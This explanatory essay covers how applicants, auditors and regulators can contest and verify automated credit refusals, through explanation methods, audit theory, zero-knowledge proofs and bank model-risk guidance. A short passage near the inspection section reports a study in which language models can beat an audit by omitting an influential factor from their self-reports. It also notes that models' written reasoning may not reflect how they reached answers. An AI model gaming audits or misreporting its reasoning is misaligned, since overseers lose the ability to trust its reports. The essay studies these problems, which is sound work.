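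They also distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 90%. Of 100 applicants who each have an 85% chance, about 85 would have repaid, so refusing them was wrong in the first sense. The lender still followed its rule correctly, because nothing in their data distinguished them from the other 15. A refusal is wrong in the second sense if the model put the applicant's chance at 85% when the true chance, given their data, was 95%. An applicant can rarely prove the first kind of mistake, because without the loan they cannot show that they would have repaid it.

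Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an explanation that offends common sense shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, not that it decided that case wrongly. For example, an unemployed customer with almost no savings was refused a furniture loan. According to DiCE, the customer would have got the loan with an overdrawn current account and three or more dependants. It seems absurd that an overdraft and more dependants should help. But the mistake may lie in the hypothetical approval, and the refusal may be sound, so the customer can reasonably distrust the model without having grounds to expect the loan.

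Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The refused applicant from earlier would have passed if the file had shown the true card use.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** If half of a set like Lin and Wang's 100 models would approve an applicant, the refusal depends on which model the lender happened to keep.
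- **Overlooked facts.** The applicant may have large savings, or a guarantor, that the model never saw and that would settle the matter.

Wrong data is the strongest of these, and the right of access already helps people find it. Disagreement between models is harder to use, because applicants cannot train rival models and a lender could reply that it has to pick one. If the lender approved everyone whom any good model would approve, it would in effect lower its pass mark. Still, if another random seed would have reversed a borderline refusal, that is a good reason to send the file to a reviewer.

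Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly call counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. That is a little harsh where the applicant also has a copy of the data, since the counterfactual then shows which wrong entry mattered. They propose letting applicants test variations of their own details on the model a limited number of times. The customer with no current account could then test the result of having an account in credit, or a job. The limit is necessary because a few well-chosen questions would reveal a formula as simple as the invented lender's.

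### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski thinks the whole approach rests on a mistaken premise. In his terms, an explanation describes how a system arrived at a result, while a justification gives the reasons why the result is right, in a form the other side can argue with. A judge deciding a case is expected to set out the facts, the law and the steps between them, not to describe their mood or the firing of their neurons. Górski argues that lenders who send consumers technical explanations are doing something like describing the neurons. He calls the outcome a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the lender has formally complied but the consumer has learned nothing usable.

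He compares a bank that buys a score from an agency to a Polish court that appoints an expert when it needs specialist knowledge. The court usually follows the expert, but it cannot simply state in its judgment that the expert has decided. Similarly, a bank should not be able to write only that the score was too low.

Part of this is clearly right. SCHUFA's points table shows how many points a person loses for a recent move, but only a justification could explain why the move should count. The two experts who asked the bank in State and colleagues' study to say why it had refused, as well as how it had decided, wanted much the same thing.

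Górski says that a justification should contain the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and a chain of argument connecting them. For the refused applicant with a score of 540, it might look like this:

- **Facts:** an income of 40,000, 60% of the card limit used and eight years of credit history.
- **Relevance:** why these data belong in the assessment, for example because people who use much of their card limit have defaulted more often in the lender's records.
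- **Standard:** why the pass mark is 600, such as the share of borrowers below it who failed to repay.
- **Connection:** why these facts put this applicant below the mark. They were 60 points short, and card use of 30% would have closed the gap.
- **Remedy:** how to correct the data, give a point of view and ask for a review.

The lender could write most of this without examining what the model did with the application, because the data are on file, the lender chose the pass mark, and the text on relevance and remedies would be the same for everyone. The exception is the connection between the applicant's data and the decision. With the invented formula, the lender can work this out in a minute, but with several hundred decision trees it needs software to find which facts made the difference. That software is the kind of technical method Górski's title is "against".

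If the lender skips that step, an employee might see that 40,000 is well below the average applicant's income and write that the income leaves too little room for the repayments. The letter would be clear, lawful and persuasive, but false, because the lender accepts people with that income and eight years of history if they use only 30% of their card limit, as this applicant really does. An applicant who believed the letter would argue about their salary and never find the error in the card entry. A SHAP chart would have been hard to understand, but it would have included card use.

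Górski could answer that judges' reasons work in the same way, since a court of appeal asks whether the stated reasons support the result and does not investigate what actually led the judge to it. But this works because a judge's reasons have to be enough to justify the decision on their own. The lender's reason would be enough only if the lender refused everyone it applied to, which it does not do here. To know that, the lender has to know how its model treats other applicants. The comparison with experts has a similar problem, because a court can read an expert's report and question its writer. A lender that has bought only a number from an agency can do neither unless its contract allows it.

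A lender can justify a refusal without understanding its model if a reviewer considers the applicant's income, debts and own explanation, and makes a fresh decision. The lender then has to justify only the reviewer's decision, even if the model's score prompted the review. American law already treats such refusals this way, since the reasons in the notice must come from what the reviewer considered. Lenders cannot use this justification for small loans that they decide without a reviewer.

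Huang and Grote use "justification" for the separate question of whether the lender should be using the model at all, that is, whether it is reliable and fair across all applicants. Experts have to establish that, and the public can only expect assurance that they have done so. On their account, the lender must show that its model is sound, while the applicant must find the error in their own case. A letter assuring applicants that the lender tests its model regularly, even if true, therefore does not help someone whose file lists the wrong card limit.

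Górski's position is milder than his title suggests. He accepts that technical methods can uncover how a system works, and wants a person to turn their results into something the consumer can act on. On this reading, justification is added to a faithful explanation, and his argument is persuasive. He also suggests that large language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation software, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. A letter written this way would be much easier to read than the LORE rule, but the applicant would be less likely to notice if the SHAP values behind it were wrong.

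## Checking an explanation without seeing the model

An applicant cannot tell whether even a clear letter is true, and a lender that controls both the model and the explanation software can mislead. Under the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, a court or data protection authority can examine information that the lender wants to keep secret, but applicants and consumer organisations usually cannot. Computer scientists have proposed two kinds of check for them. People can pool many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions, or the lender can supply a cryptographic proof that it calculated the explanation by a fixed method.

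### Pooling decisions and explanations

Pooling works only if each explanation also covers other people. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore treats an explanation as a region, meaning the set of applicants it covers, paired with a simple rule that should predict the model's decision for everyone in that region. Anchors, which writes short if-then rules, provides both parts. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, implies a region but doesn't specify where it ends.

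Suppose the invented lender tells the refused applicant, "We refuse people who earn less than 45,000 and use more than half of their card limit." An auditor collects the records of 400 people and finds 50 who meet both conditions. The lender approved five of them because they had long credit histories. Each year of history adds 10 points, so with 15 years instead of eight the refused applicant would have scored 610 and passed. The rule is wrong for 10% of the people it covers, a figure that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the local loss.

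The auditor aims to estimate what share of applicants receive a bad explanation, meaning one whose local loss is at least some set threshold, say 10%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low share as only a minimum condition for trusting a lender, since a rule can predict decisions well and still mislead in some other way.

In this set-up the auditor, who may be a regulator or a group of customers, never sees the model, only the data, decisions and explanations of *n* people. These people must be a random sample of everyone the lender deals with. A consumer organisation would find such a sample hard to get, because most of the people who write to it will have been refused by the lender. Their records cannot contradict a rule about refusals. Only the records of the five approved people could do that, and those people had no reason to complain.

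The 2022 paper *XAudit* found that explanations can, on average, considerably reduce the number of questions an auditor has to ask a model. It left open what happens when the explanations are incorrect, which is the case that matters to a suspicious applicant.

### Locality and the number of records

The number of records an auditor needs depends mainly on how many people each explanation covers. An explanation that covers only one applicant can never be wrong, but it adds nothing to the decision. One that covers everybody would have to reproduce the whole model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the *locality* of a lender's explanations, written λ, as the share of people covered by the narrowest explanation. If that explanation covers one applicant in eight, λ is 1/8.

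They prove a lower bound, meaning a number of records that is not enough. Any auditor can fail with

n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

records, where ε is the error that the auditor tolerates and c₀ and c₁ are fixed numbers. More exactly, for every auditor there is some model, with some set of explanations, for which the auditor's estimate misses by more than the tolerated error at least a third of the time. Simple if-then rules are enough to cause this. When ε is small the exponent is close to 1, so halving the locality roughly doubles the number of records.

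The bound holds because only people inside a region can test its rule. With a locality of one in a thousand, an auditor has to collect about a thousand records to find one person who tests the narrowest explanation. Combining records from many regions with one or two people in each does not help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing two groups of models with different shares of bad explanations. Unless some region contains a minimum number of people, the records look the same whichever group the model comes from, so the regions provide no evidence to combine.

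Their upper bound gives a number of records that is enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

n ≈ 1 ÷ ε₂² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

where γ is the threshold for a bad explanation, ε₁ is the tolerated error in that threshold and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the estimated share. The auditor splits the records in half, takes explanations from one half and tests them on the people in the other. The first term is the cost of estimating a share from a sample, and the second is the cost of getting enough people into each region. With γ and ε₁ at 10%, ε₂ at 1% and a locality of 1/8, the formula gives 90,000 records, which a large lender has. With a locality of one in a million it gives about ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

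A region can easily become that small. Suppose a model has 20 independent, evenly spread inputs, and an explanation covers half the range of each. The share of people who fall inside the region is then (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The next table shows how this affects testing an explanation that is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. The auditor needs about 29 people inside the region for a 95% chance of finding at least one exception, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ is about 0.95.

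| Inputs restricted to half their range | Share of people covered | Records needed, on average, to find 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 232 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 30,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 30 million |

Thirty million is nearly half the number of people on whom SCHUFA holds data.

Credit data are easier to audit than this example. Inputs are not independent, because people with high incomes tend to have high card limits, so more people fall inside a region than the multiplication suggests. A rule also need not restrict every input. One with three conditions covers the same share of people whether the model has three inputs or 250. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, which looks for the widest region it can find, can give auditable explanations for tables with few inputs. They did not test credit records, and their most pessimistic results come from images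 and from an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres. In that example, any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs that is less than one in a billion. The constant in their proof of the lower bound is small (it involves dividing by 2,592), so the theorem is better evidence of how fast the requirement grows than of any particular number.

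The Vienna professor's list in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case was in effect an audit of this kind. The formula had to give the right score for everyone on the list, so the locality was 1. Every record therefore tested the formula, and 25 to 100 records could expose a badly wrong one.

A more serious gap in the theory is SHAP, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had to leave out because its output contains neither a region nor a rule. An applicant with a SHAP explanation can check little beyond whether the shares add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. The reasons in an American adverse action notice are even harder to test. A reason such as "Length of credit history" implies nothing about other applicants, so they cannot refute it by pooling their letters, however many they collect.

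### What an honest explanation tells an outsider

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados, Bhattacharjee, von Luxburg and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an outsider learns from an honest explanation. It starts with all the models the lender might be using, such as all possible decision trees. The decision on one applicant rules out every tree that would have decided differently, and the explanation then rules out the remaining trees that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation counts as informative only if the trees still left are less complex as a group, measured by how well the group could fit random results.

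By this standard, SHAP and Anchors are not informative about decision trees, and counterfactual explanations are not informative about models whose scores vary smoothly with the inputs. SHAP and Anchors become informative if the outsider also knows that the tree is shallow, meaning that it applies only a few tests in a row. The lender could also add information to a single explanation, for instance that it holds for a whole region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions.

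The mathematics doesn't require that conclusion, because it measures what someone learns about the whole model. An applicant who hears that 30% card use would have led to approval learns almost nothing about how the lender treats other people, but does learn what they would have needed to change. The result is more troubling for auditors, who want to know about other people. A stated region would help auditors in particular, because they also need it for pooling.

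An auditor could instead train a stand-in model on the lender's decisions and explain that model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tried this by repeating an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup. The stand-ins were about equally accurate, but SHAP gave the inputs different importances depending on the stand-in. The same problem arose with Lin and Wang's 100 credit models, except that here none of the models made the decisions.

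### A commitment and a proof

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object in *ExpProof* that pooling leaves the whole burden on customers, who cannot collect enough records. Their system requires the lender to prove that its explanation is correct, using two cryptographic tools.

A *commitment* ties a lender to one model without revealing it. The lender puts the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, through a mathematical function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.

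A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that a calculation with the secret weights gave a certain result. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that they qualify for an income-dependent benefit without revealing their income. Software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, and the proof shows that the citizen knows a secret number for which every step is correct. An honest person can always produce a valid proof, and the chance that a false claim passes is negligible.

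In ExpProof the lender is the one with the secret, and a decision goes through these steps:

1. Before it takes applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a random number of its own. The general design of the model, such as the number of layers, is public. The settings of the explanation method are public too, or the lender commits to them.
2. The applicant submits their data and adds a random number.
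3. The lender runs the model on the data and gets a decision.
4. The software adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate several hundred hypothetical people whose data differ slightly from the applicant's. The lender fixed its number before it knew the applicant's, so neither side can choose these people.
5. The lender runs the model on all of them and fits a linear formula to the decisions, as LIME does. The inputs with the largest weights in that formula are the explanation.
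6. The lender produces a proof covering the decision, the choice of hypothetical people, the model's decisions on them and the fitted formula.
7. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments, the applicant's data, the decision and the explanation. If any of these differs from what the lender used, the check fails.

The formula in step 5 is the one that minimises

sum of [closeness × (model's decision − formula's prediction)²] + penalty × (total size of the weights)

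where "closeness" gives more influence to hypothetical people who resemble the applicant, and the penalty keeps most weights at zero so that the explanation stays short. Repeating the search for the best formula inside a proof would be very expensive. Yadav and colleagues use a shortcut from optimisation theory: a second, related calculation gives a figure that the minimum cannot fall below. If the lender's formula reaches 10.3 and the second calculation shows that no formula can get below 10.2, the lender's formula is within 0.1 of the best. The proof has to verify only these two figures, and the system accepts the formula if the gap is small enough.

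### Speed, size and quality

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public data sets: Adult (14 inputs), a set of credit card defaults (23 inputs) and German Credit (20 inputs). They trained small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) with only five or six trees. They ran the proofs on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, using 300 hypothetical people per explanation.

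They also built a variant, BorderLIME, which starts from the applicant and moves in small steps in several random directions until the model's decision changes. It then explains the decision at the nearest point where it changes.

| Model and method | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
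| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

A phone can check the proofs, and they are small enough to attach to an email. Producing them takes more computation. The Austrian energy supplier that received at least 6,000 applications a month would need 117 hours of server time each month for the fastest combination and 846 for the slowest, which is longer than a month. In the slowest case, it could buy a second server or produce proofs only for applicants who ask.

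The models were tiny compared with those of real lenders, which may combine hundreds of trees. Yadav and colleagues did not measure how the time grows with the number of trees. Later work suggests that the explanation takes most of the time. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) proved a single decision by a small neural network for German Credit in 0.74 seconds on a desktop computer. An explanation needs several hundred decisions and a fitted formula.

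Proofs for very large models are now short, but they are still expensive to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extends them to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and keeps proof size and checking time constant regardless of the model's size. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing AI systems in use, rates the technique as needing research and development because producing proofs for the largest models costs orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable. None of the four vendors in that survey offers it. Credit models are far smaller than language models, so this rating is weak evidence of whether the technique is viable for lenders.

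Yadav and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations by drawing 1,000 random points close to the applicant and counting how often the fitted formula and the model gave the same decision. The versions of LIME hardly differed, given the margins of error, though BorderLIME did at least as well as ordinary LIME and sometimes better. Raising the number of hypothetical people from 300 to 5,000 improved the results for all versions. Yadav and colleagues recommend a simplified version of LIME that treats all the hypothetical people as equally close, because it takes less computation to prove and is about as accurate.

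This measure can give a perfect score to an explanation that gives no weight to any input. Suppose the invented lender used ExpProof, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, is 20,000 for income, 25 percentage points for card use and six years for credit history. One version of the system varies each input by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which here means 4,000 in income, 5 percentage points of card use and 1.2 years of credit history. A hypothetical person with the best values in these ranges would score 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 points more than the refused applicant and reach 570. The model would therefore refuse all 300, and with no differences to explain, the formula would give no weight to any input. It would also match the model on every nearby person in the quality test, because both would always answer "refuse".

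BorderLIME is designed to solve this problem. For the invented applicant, it would raise income, reduce card use or lengthen the history until the score reached the pass mark, where all three inputs would matter. But it would then explain the decision on a hypothetical person near the pass mark, as in the American method that compares refused applicants with people who only just passed.

### What a valid proof leaves open

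With ordinary LIME, the invented lender could attach a valid proof to its empty explanation. The proof shows that the lender followed the fixed method, but not that the method describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues say that explanations also have to be faithful and stable, and that their system deals only with verification. Someone still has to choose the method, and different measures of faithfulness rank different methods as best.

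A valid proof does not show that the data are true. The lender can prove that its model refuses someone who uses 60% of their card limit, even if that figure is wrong for this applicant. But the applicant's software needs the exact data to check the proof, so the lender has to provide them, and the applicant can see the 60% figure.

A proof also does not show that the lender followed the score. It covers only the model's output, and the refusal may have come from a reviewer who overrode an approval or from a separate rule about bankruptcies. If the proof confirms an approval but the letter is a refusal, the applicant at least knows that something other than the model's output decided the case. If the proof confirms a refusal, the model may have decided the case, or a reviewer may have refused for their own reasons.

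Scaramuzza and colleagues add that a firm may run a different model from the one it committed to. A proof about the committed model doesn't show that the lender's live system used that model when it refused the application. They suggest closing this gap with special hardware that reports which software is running, or with a log that links every decision to the committed model. They write that such proofs "relocate" the need for trust, from the firm's honesty to the soundness of the cryptography and the way the firm ties its model to the proof.

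Rounding can also matter near the pass mark. Proof software works with whole numbers, so the lender has to round its model. Yadav and colleagues lost about 1% of accuracy on test data this way. Scaramuzza and colleagues report relative errors of up to 0.001 with current tools, which is 0.6 points on a score of 600. If the pass mark is 600, an applicant who scores 600.3 in the lender's system could pass there and fail in the version the proof covers. The lender can avoid this by using the rounded model for the decision too.

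Finally, the proof doesn't check whether the committed model is fair or well trained. Yadav and colleagues point out that only a separate proof about training could address some of these problems. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, the program that Lin and Wang used for their credit models. These proofs could show that a lender followed a stated training procedure, but not that the training data were good.

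The zero-knowledge proof hides only what the explanation itself doesn't reveal. A lender with a complex model reveals little of it by sending each applicant a few weights, but applicants could reconstruct a simple linear formula from a few explanations.

### Inspection with full access

An authority that has the model, the applicant's data and the explanation software can repeat the calculation. It can also make checks that neither pooling nor a proof allows. It can run the model with 30% card use to see whether the refusal would have been reversed, ask the credit agency where the 60% came from, and read the log to see whether a reviewer intervened. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor with more access is the only way forward for complex models with many inputs, but they leave open exactly what access the auditor needs.

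Lenders that use SHAP often rely on approximations. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for neural networks, or proven limits on them. Such an inspector could use it to check whether a lender's approximation had changed the order of the reasons in a letter. The lender can't let its customers make the same check without showing them the model.

An inspector with little time also has to decide which parts of an explanation to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this with five language models that had to report how much each factor influenced their answers. If the choice of checks depends entirely on the explanation, the model can do better by leaving a factor out. Reserving a small part of the same budget of checks for ones that do not depend on the explanation removes this advantage. Credit models differ from language models,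 but the result should carry over because the lender has the same incentive. An authority that examines only the three reasons named in a letter will not find a fourth, so it should also test some inputs that the letter does not mention.

| | Pooled records | ExpProof | Inspection with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can carry out the check | Anyone with enough random records | The applicant | An authority or court |
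| What a pass establishes | The stated rules predict most decisions | The committed model and the fixed method gave this decision and explanation | Whatever the inspector tested |
| Would it reveal the wrong card limit? | No | Only if the applicant spots it in the data | Yes, if the inspector asks the agency |
| Does the lender disclose its model? | No | No | Yes, in confidence |

An authority can inspect only some files, whereas a lender can attach a proof to every refusal. Applicants also have to rely on the authority's word, which is the objection the Vienna court raised.

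Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, combine proofs with human judgement. In their design, a model compares satellite images to decide whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury votes on the case and can ask for an explanation with a proof that it came from the same model. Although the model was small, combining many smaller proofs into one took more than two hours on a laptop. Checking the proof took about half a second. They built the proofs but not the voting, so their work does not show whether jurors would decide better with a proved explanation than with an ordinary one.

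### What the law would have to add

No credit law covered so far requires lenders to take part in pooling or to supply proofs. To make pooling possible, the law would have to require every explanation to state whom it covers and to cover a minimum share of applicants, such as one in a hundred. It would also have to say what share of exceptions makes an explanation unacceptable, since almost any simple rule about a complex model has some. The auditor would need a right to a random sample of the lender's decisions, including approvals. Those records contain other people's finances, so in practice a public body or an organisation with a duty of confidentiality would have to hold them. An authority with that much access might as well ask for the model itself.

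A duty to supply proofs would be easier for applicants to use but much harder to write. The law would have to settle at least these points:

- which explanation method lenders must use, with which settings, because a proof is worth no more than the method it certifies;
- where lenders publish their commitments and how they announce a new model, so that every applicant can see that the lender uses one model for everybody;
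- who approves the software that checks the proofs, because few applicants could tell a sound program from a faulty one;
- how the lender connects the proved output to its actual decision, including decisions by reviewers.

American law already covers part of the first point. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two accepted ways of choosing reasons, and both use only averages and subtractions. For a scoring formula like the invented lender's, proving that the letter names the largest shortfalls should take far less computation than proving a LIME explanation. The lender would commit to its formula and to the averages of its reference group, and the applicant would learn the order of the reasons but not the points. This could suit a lender whose scoring formula is simple but secret, but it would not help with a model made of several hundred decision trees, where someone first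 has to decide how to divide a joint effect among the inputs.

Proofs that serve as evidence may also have to last for years. ExpProof relies on cryptography that, according to Scaramuzza and colleagues, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Some alternatives should resist such a computer, but their proofs are larger and take longer to check. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet Austria has lasted long enough to make this a practical question for anyone drafting such a duty.

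Inspection needs the least new law, mainly a duty for data protection authorities to compare the explanation with the model when an applicant asks, and a deadline for doing so. Lenders would have to keep each version of a model, the settings of the explanation software and the data for each decision, because an inspector who receives a retrained model a year later is not examining the one that made the decision. The authority would also need staff who can run the model, or money to hire experts like the Vienna professor.

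Proofs could take over part of that work. An authority could examine a committed model once, with full access, and decide whether the explanation method describes it well enough. The proofs would then show that each letter was based on that model, and the authority could spend its time on the data and on what reviewers do. Yadav and colleagues regard their system as a complement to work on faithful explanations, which fits this division. This would still require an authority willing to do the first examination properly, and lenders that don't retrain their models faster than the authority can examine them.

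## What bank supervisors ask lenders to show

Large banks already employ people to test the models their colleagues have built or bought, and these testers have the full access that an outside inspector would need. Bank supervisors tell banks what the testing should cover. Bankers call this field model risk management. Model risk is the possibility that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

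Supervisors wrote these rules to keep banks sound, and the rules barely cover refusal letters to applicants. They still matter to applicants because the bank's own testing may be the only check on a credit model before it starts refusing people. *Managing explanations*, which the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements published in September 2025, examines whether the rules require banks to understand their models and how supervisors should change the rules. Its proposals are the views of its four authors and are not binding.

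### Testing a model from the inside

Validation tests whether a model works as intended and where it stops working. The Federal Reserve currently describes it in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2 after its letter number.

Validators begin with the design, which the guidance calls "conceptual soundness". A validator who reads the invented lender's formula will notice that the points for credit history have no ceiling. Someone with no income, a fully used card and 40 years of history scores 500 − 200 + 400 = 700, which is above the pass mark of 600, and gets the loan. The developers can easily fix that. Nobody can check several hundred decision trees by reading them, so validators have to test the model on invented applicants or use software such as SHAP, and they may miss a case like this one.

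They then compare the model's forecasts with what happened. If the forecast default rate for a group of borrowers was 4% and the actual rate was 9%, something is wrong. This comparison leaves out everyone the lender refused, because they had no loan to repay or default on. After the launch, the bank repeats the checks as its customers, products and the economy change.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. A validator can therefore discover that a model is bad, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do. But the validator works for the bank, and the guidance doesn't call for the bank to show applicants the validator's findings.

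Vendor models are harder to validate because the vendor may withhold the code, data and method. Under SR 26-2, supervisors still expect the bank to develop an understanding of the vendor's design and development data, and to keep checking the results. A lender that buys only a score can at least check results fairly well by comparing scores with its own customers' repayments.

### Explainability between the lines

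Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name. Supervisors may not have had advanced AI in mind when they wrote the others, but several of the ordinary requirements presuppose that somebody can explain the model:

- Boards and senior managers should understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them.
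- Documentation should set out a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits.
- Independent validators should judge whether the design makes sense.
- Under the American guidance of 2011, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results look odd.

A model of several hundred trees can fail all of these even if every forecast it gives is good. The Swiss banking law site CDBF, commenting on the paper, concludes that the rules, if strictly applied, would in effect prohibit the most advanced AI models.

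Guidelines also require banks to rate each model's risk and test the riskier ones more rigorously. An opaque model in an important role gets a high rating, so explainability matters most for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the rules lead to this result "somewhat ironically", but it seems appropriate, since a three-line formula doesn't need a demanding explanation rule.

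Supervisors differ on how well a bank must understand a model it buys from a vendor. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said that they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. For vendor models, the 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's principles accept validation based on the best available information. The United Arab Emirates' standards are much stricter and forbid a bank to treat a vendor's model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. That rule would probably keep many purchased credit models out of use, or lead vendors to disclose more.

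Explanation software does not remove the difficulty, because its methods have their own weaknesses. The paper lists five, and the examples below apply them to refusal letters.

| Weakness | What it could mean for an applicant |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the explanation may not match what the model did | The letter blames income, but card use caused the refusal |
| Instability: small changes in the data can change the explanation drastically | Two almost identical applicants get different main reasons |
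| Inability to generalise: the explanation may fail for a wider population | A stated rule about card use is false for people with long credit histories |
| No ground truth: no universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two tests of the same letter reach opposite verdicts |
| Misleading interpretations: a false explanation can sound plausible | Nobody questions "short credit history" because it sounds sensible |

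The paper suggests that supervisors may have to require several methods, since one may not give them enough information. This helps when the methods agree, but when they disagree, there is no accepted measure for deciding between them. The bank still has to choose a method, and it may well choose the one it likes best.

### Requirements that vary, and a waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree, and expect a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable to answer something like "yes, to a certain extent". The degree they would require depends on how the bank uses the model. A model needs more explanation if the bank will have to account for its decisions to customers or supervisors, or if mistakes would be expensive. The right kind of explanation also depends on the audience, and the paper suggests that a counterfactual explanation may be more useful to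 a refused borrower.

For critical decisions, supervisors could require models that people can read, or at least explanation methods that are informative enough. Developers who want to use a more complex model would have to justify it by comparing it with simpler models, including on inputs very different from the usual ones.

The boldest proposal is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. The bank would also need safeguards, such as:

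- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, also by third parties;
- monitoring of its output;
- stronger data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations.

The bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly where mistakes could seriously hurt consumers or the bank itself. The proposed compromise is narrower for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors might allow opaque models only for some types of exposure, or apply a higher floor to the capital requirement those models produce.

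The paper proposes no separate regime for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but it explains why they fit the rules badly. These models pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Banks seldom know what data the developer used to train the model, and may never find out. Newer models write out their reasoning before answering, but that text may not describe how the model reached the answer, so a validator can't accept it as evidence. According to the paper, this lack of explainability may confine such models to low-risk work. Banks that use them for riskier work could disclose how they make the output more reliable, for instance by training the model on relevant data or having it draw on a fixed set of documents.

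### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk management. On 17 April 2026 both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, from the consultancy Management Solutions, finds that the new guidance keeps the foundations of the old but is more proportional and less prescriptive. SR 26-2 still covers validation, monitoring, documentation and control of vendor models.

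The new text says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally leaves out smaller banks unless their models expose them to significant risk.

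How much effort a bank puts into a model depends on how material the model is. Materiality combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure, which can be measured by the size of the portfolio. For a model it considers immaterial, the bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important. Materiality reflects a model's importance to the bank. A model for small instalment loans may cover a tiny part of a large bank's balance sheet and still determine whether thousands of people can replace a broken fridge. The guidance generally treats models that manage financial risk as riskier, which favours closer scrutiny of such a model, but the bank itself judges how material it is.

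SR 26-2 covers explainability in less detail than the Basel proposals. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check a design where theory is of little use, and comparison with other models as an alternative, so a bank could choose the comparison and never produce an explanation. The OCC's 2021 handbook asked banks to determine whether the level of explainability was appropriate for a model's use, but SR 26-2 contains no such instruction. Because it sets no explainability standard, an American bank needs no waiver to use an opaque model and doesn't have to prove beforehand that the model is better.

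A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance still covers credit models made of decision trees, which are neither generative nor agentic. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA and dated 9 July, still described that request as planned.

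### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's guidelines are broader. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They take effect in two phases. According to Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, transparency and explainability are in the second phase, which institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet.

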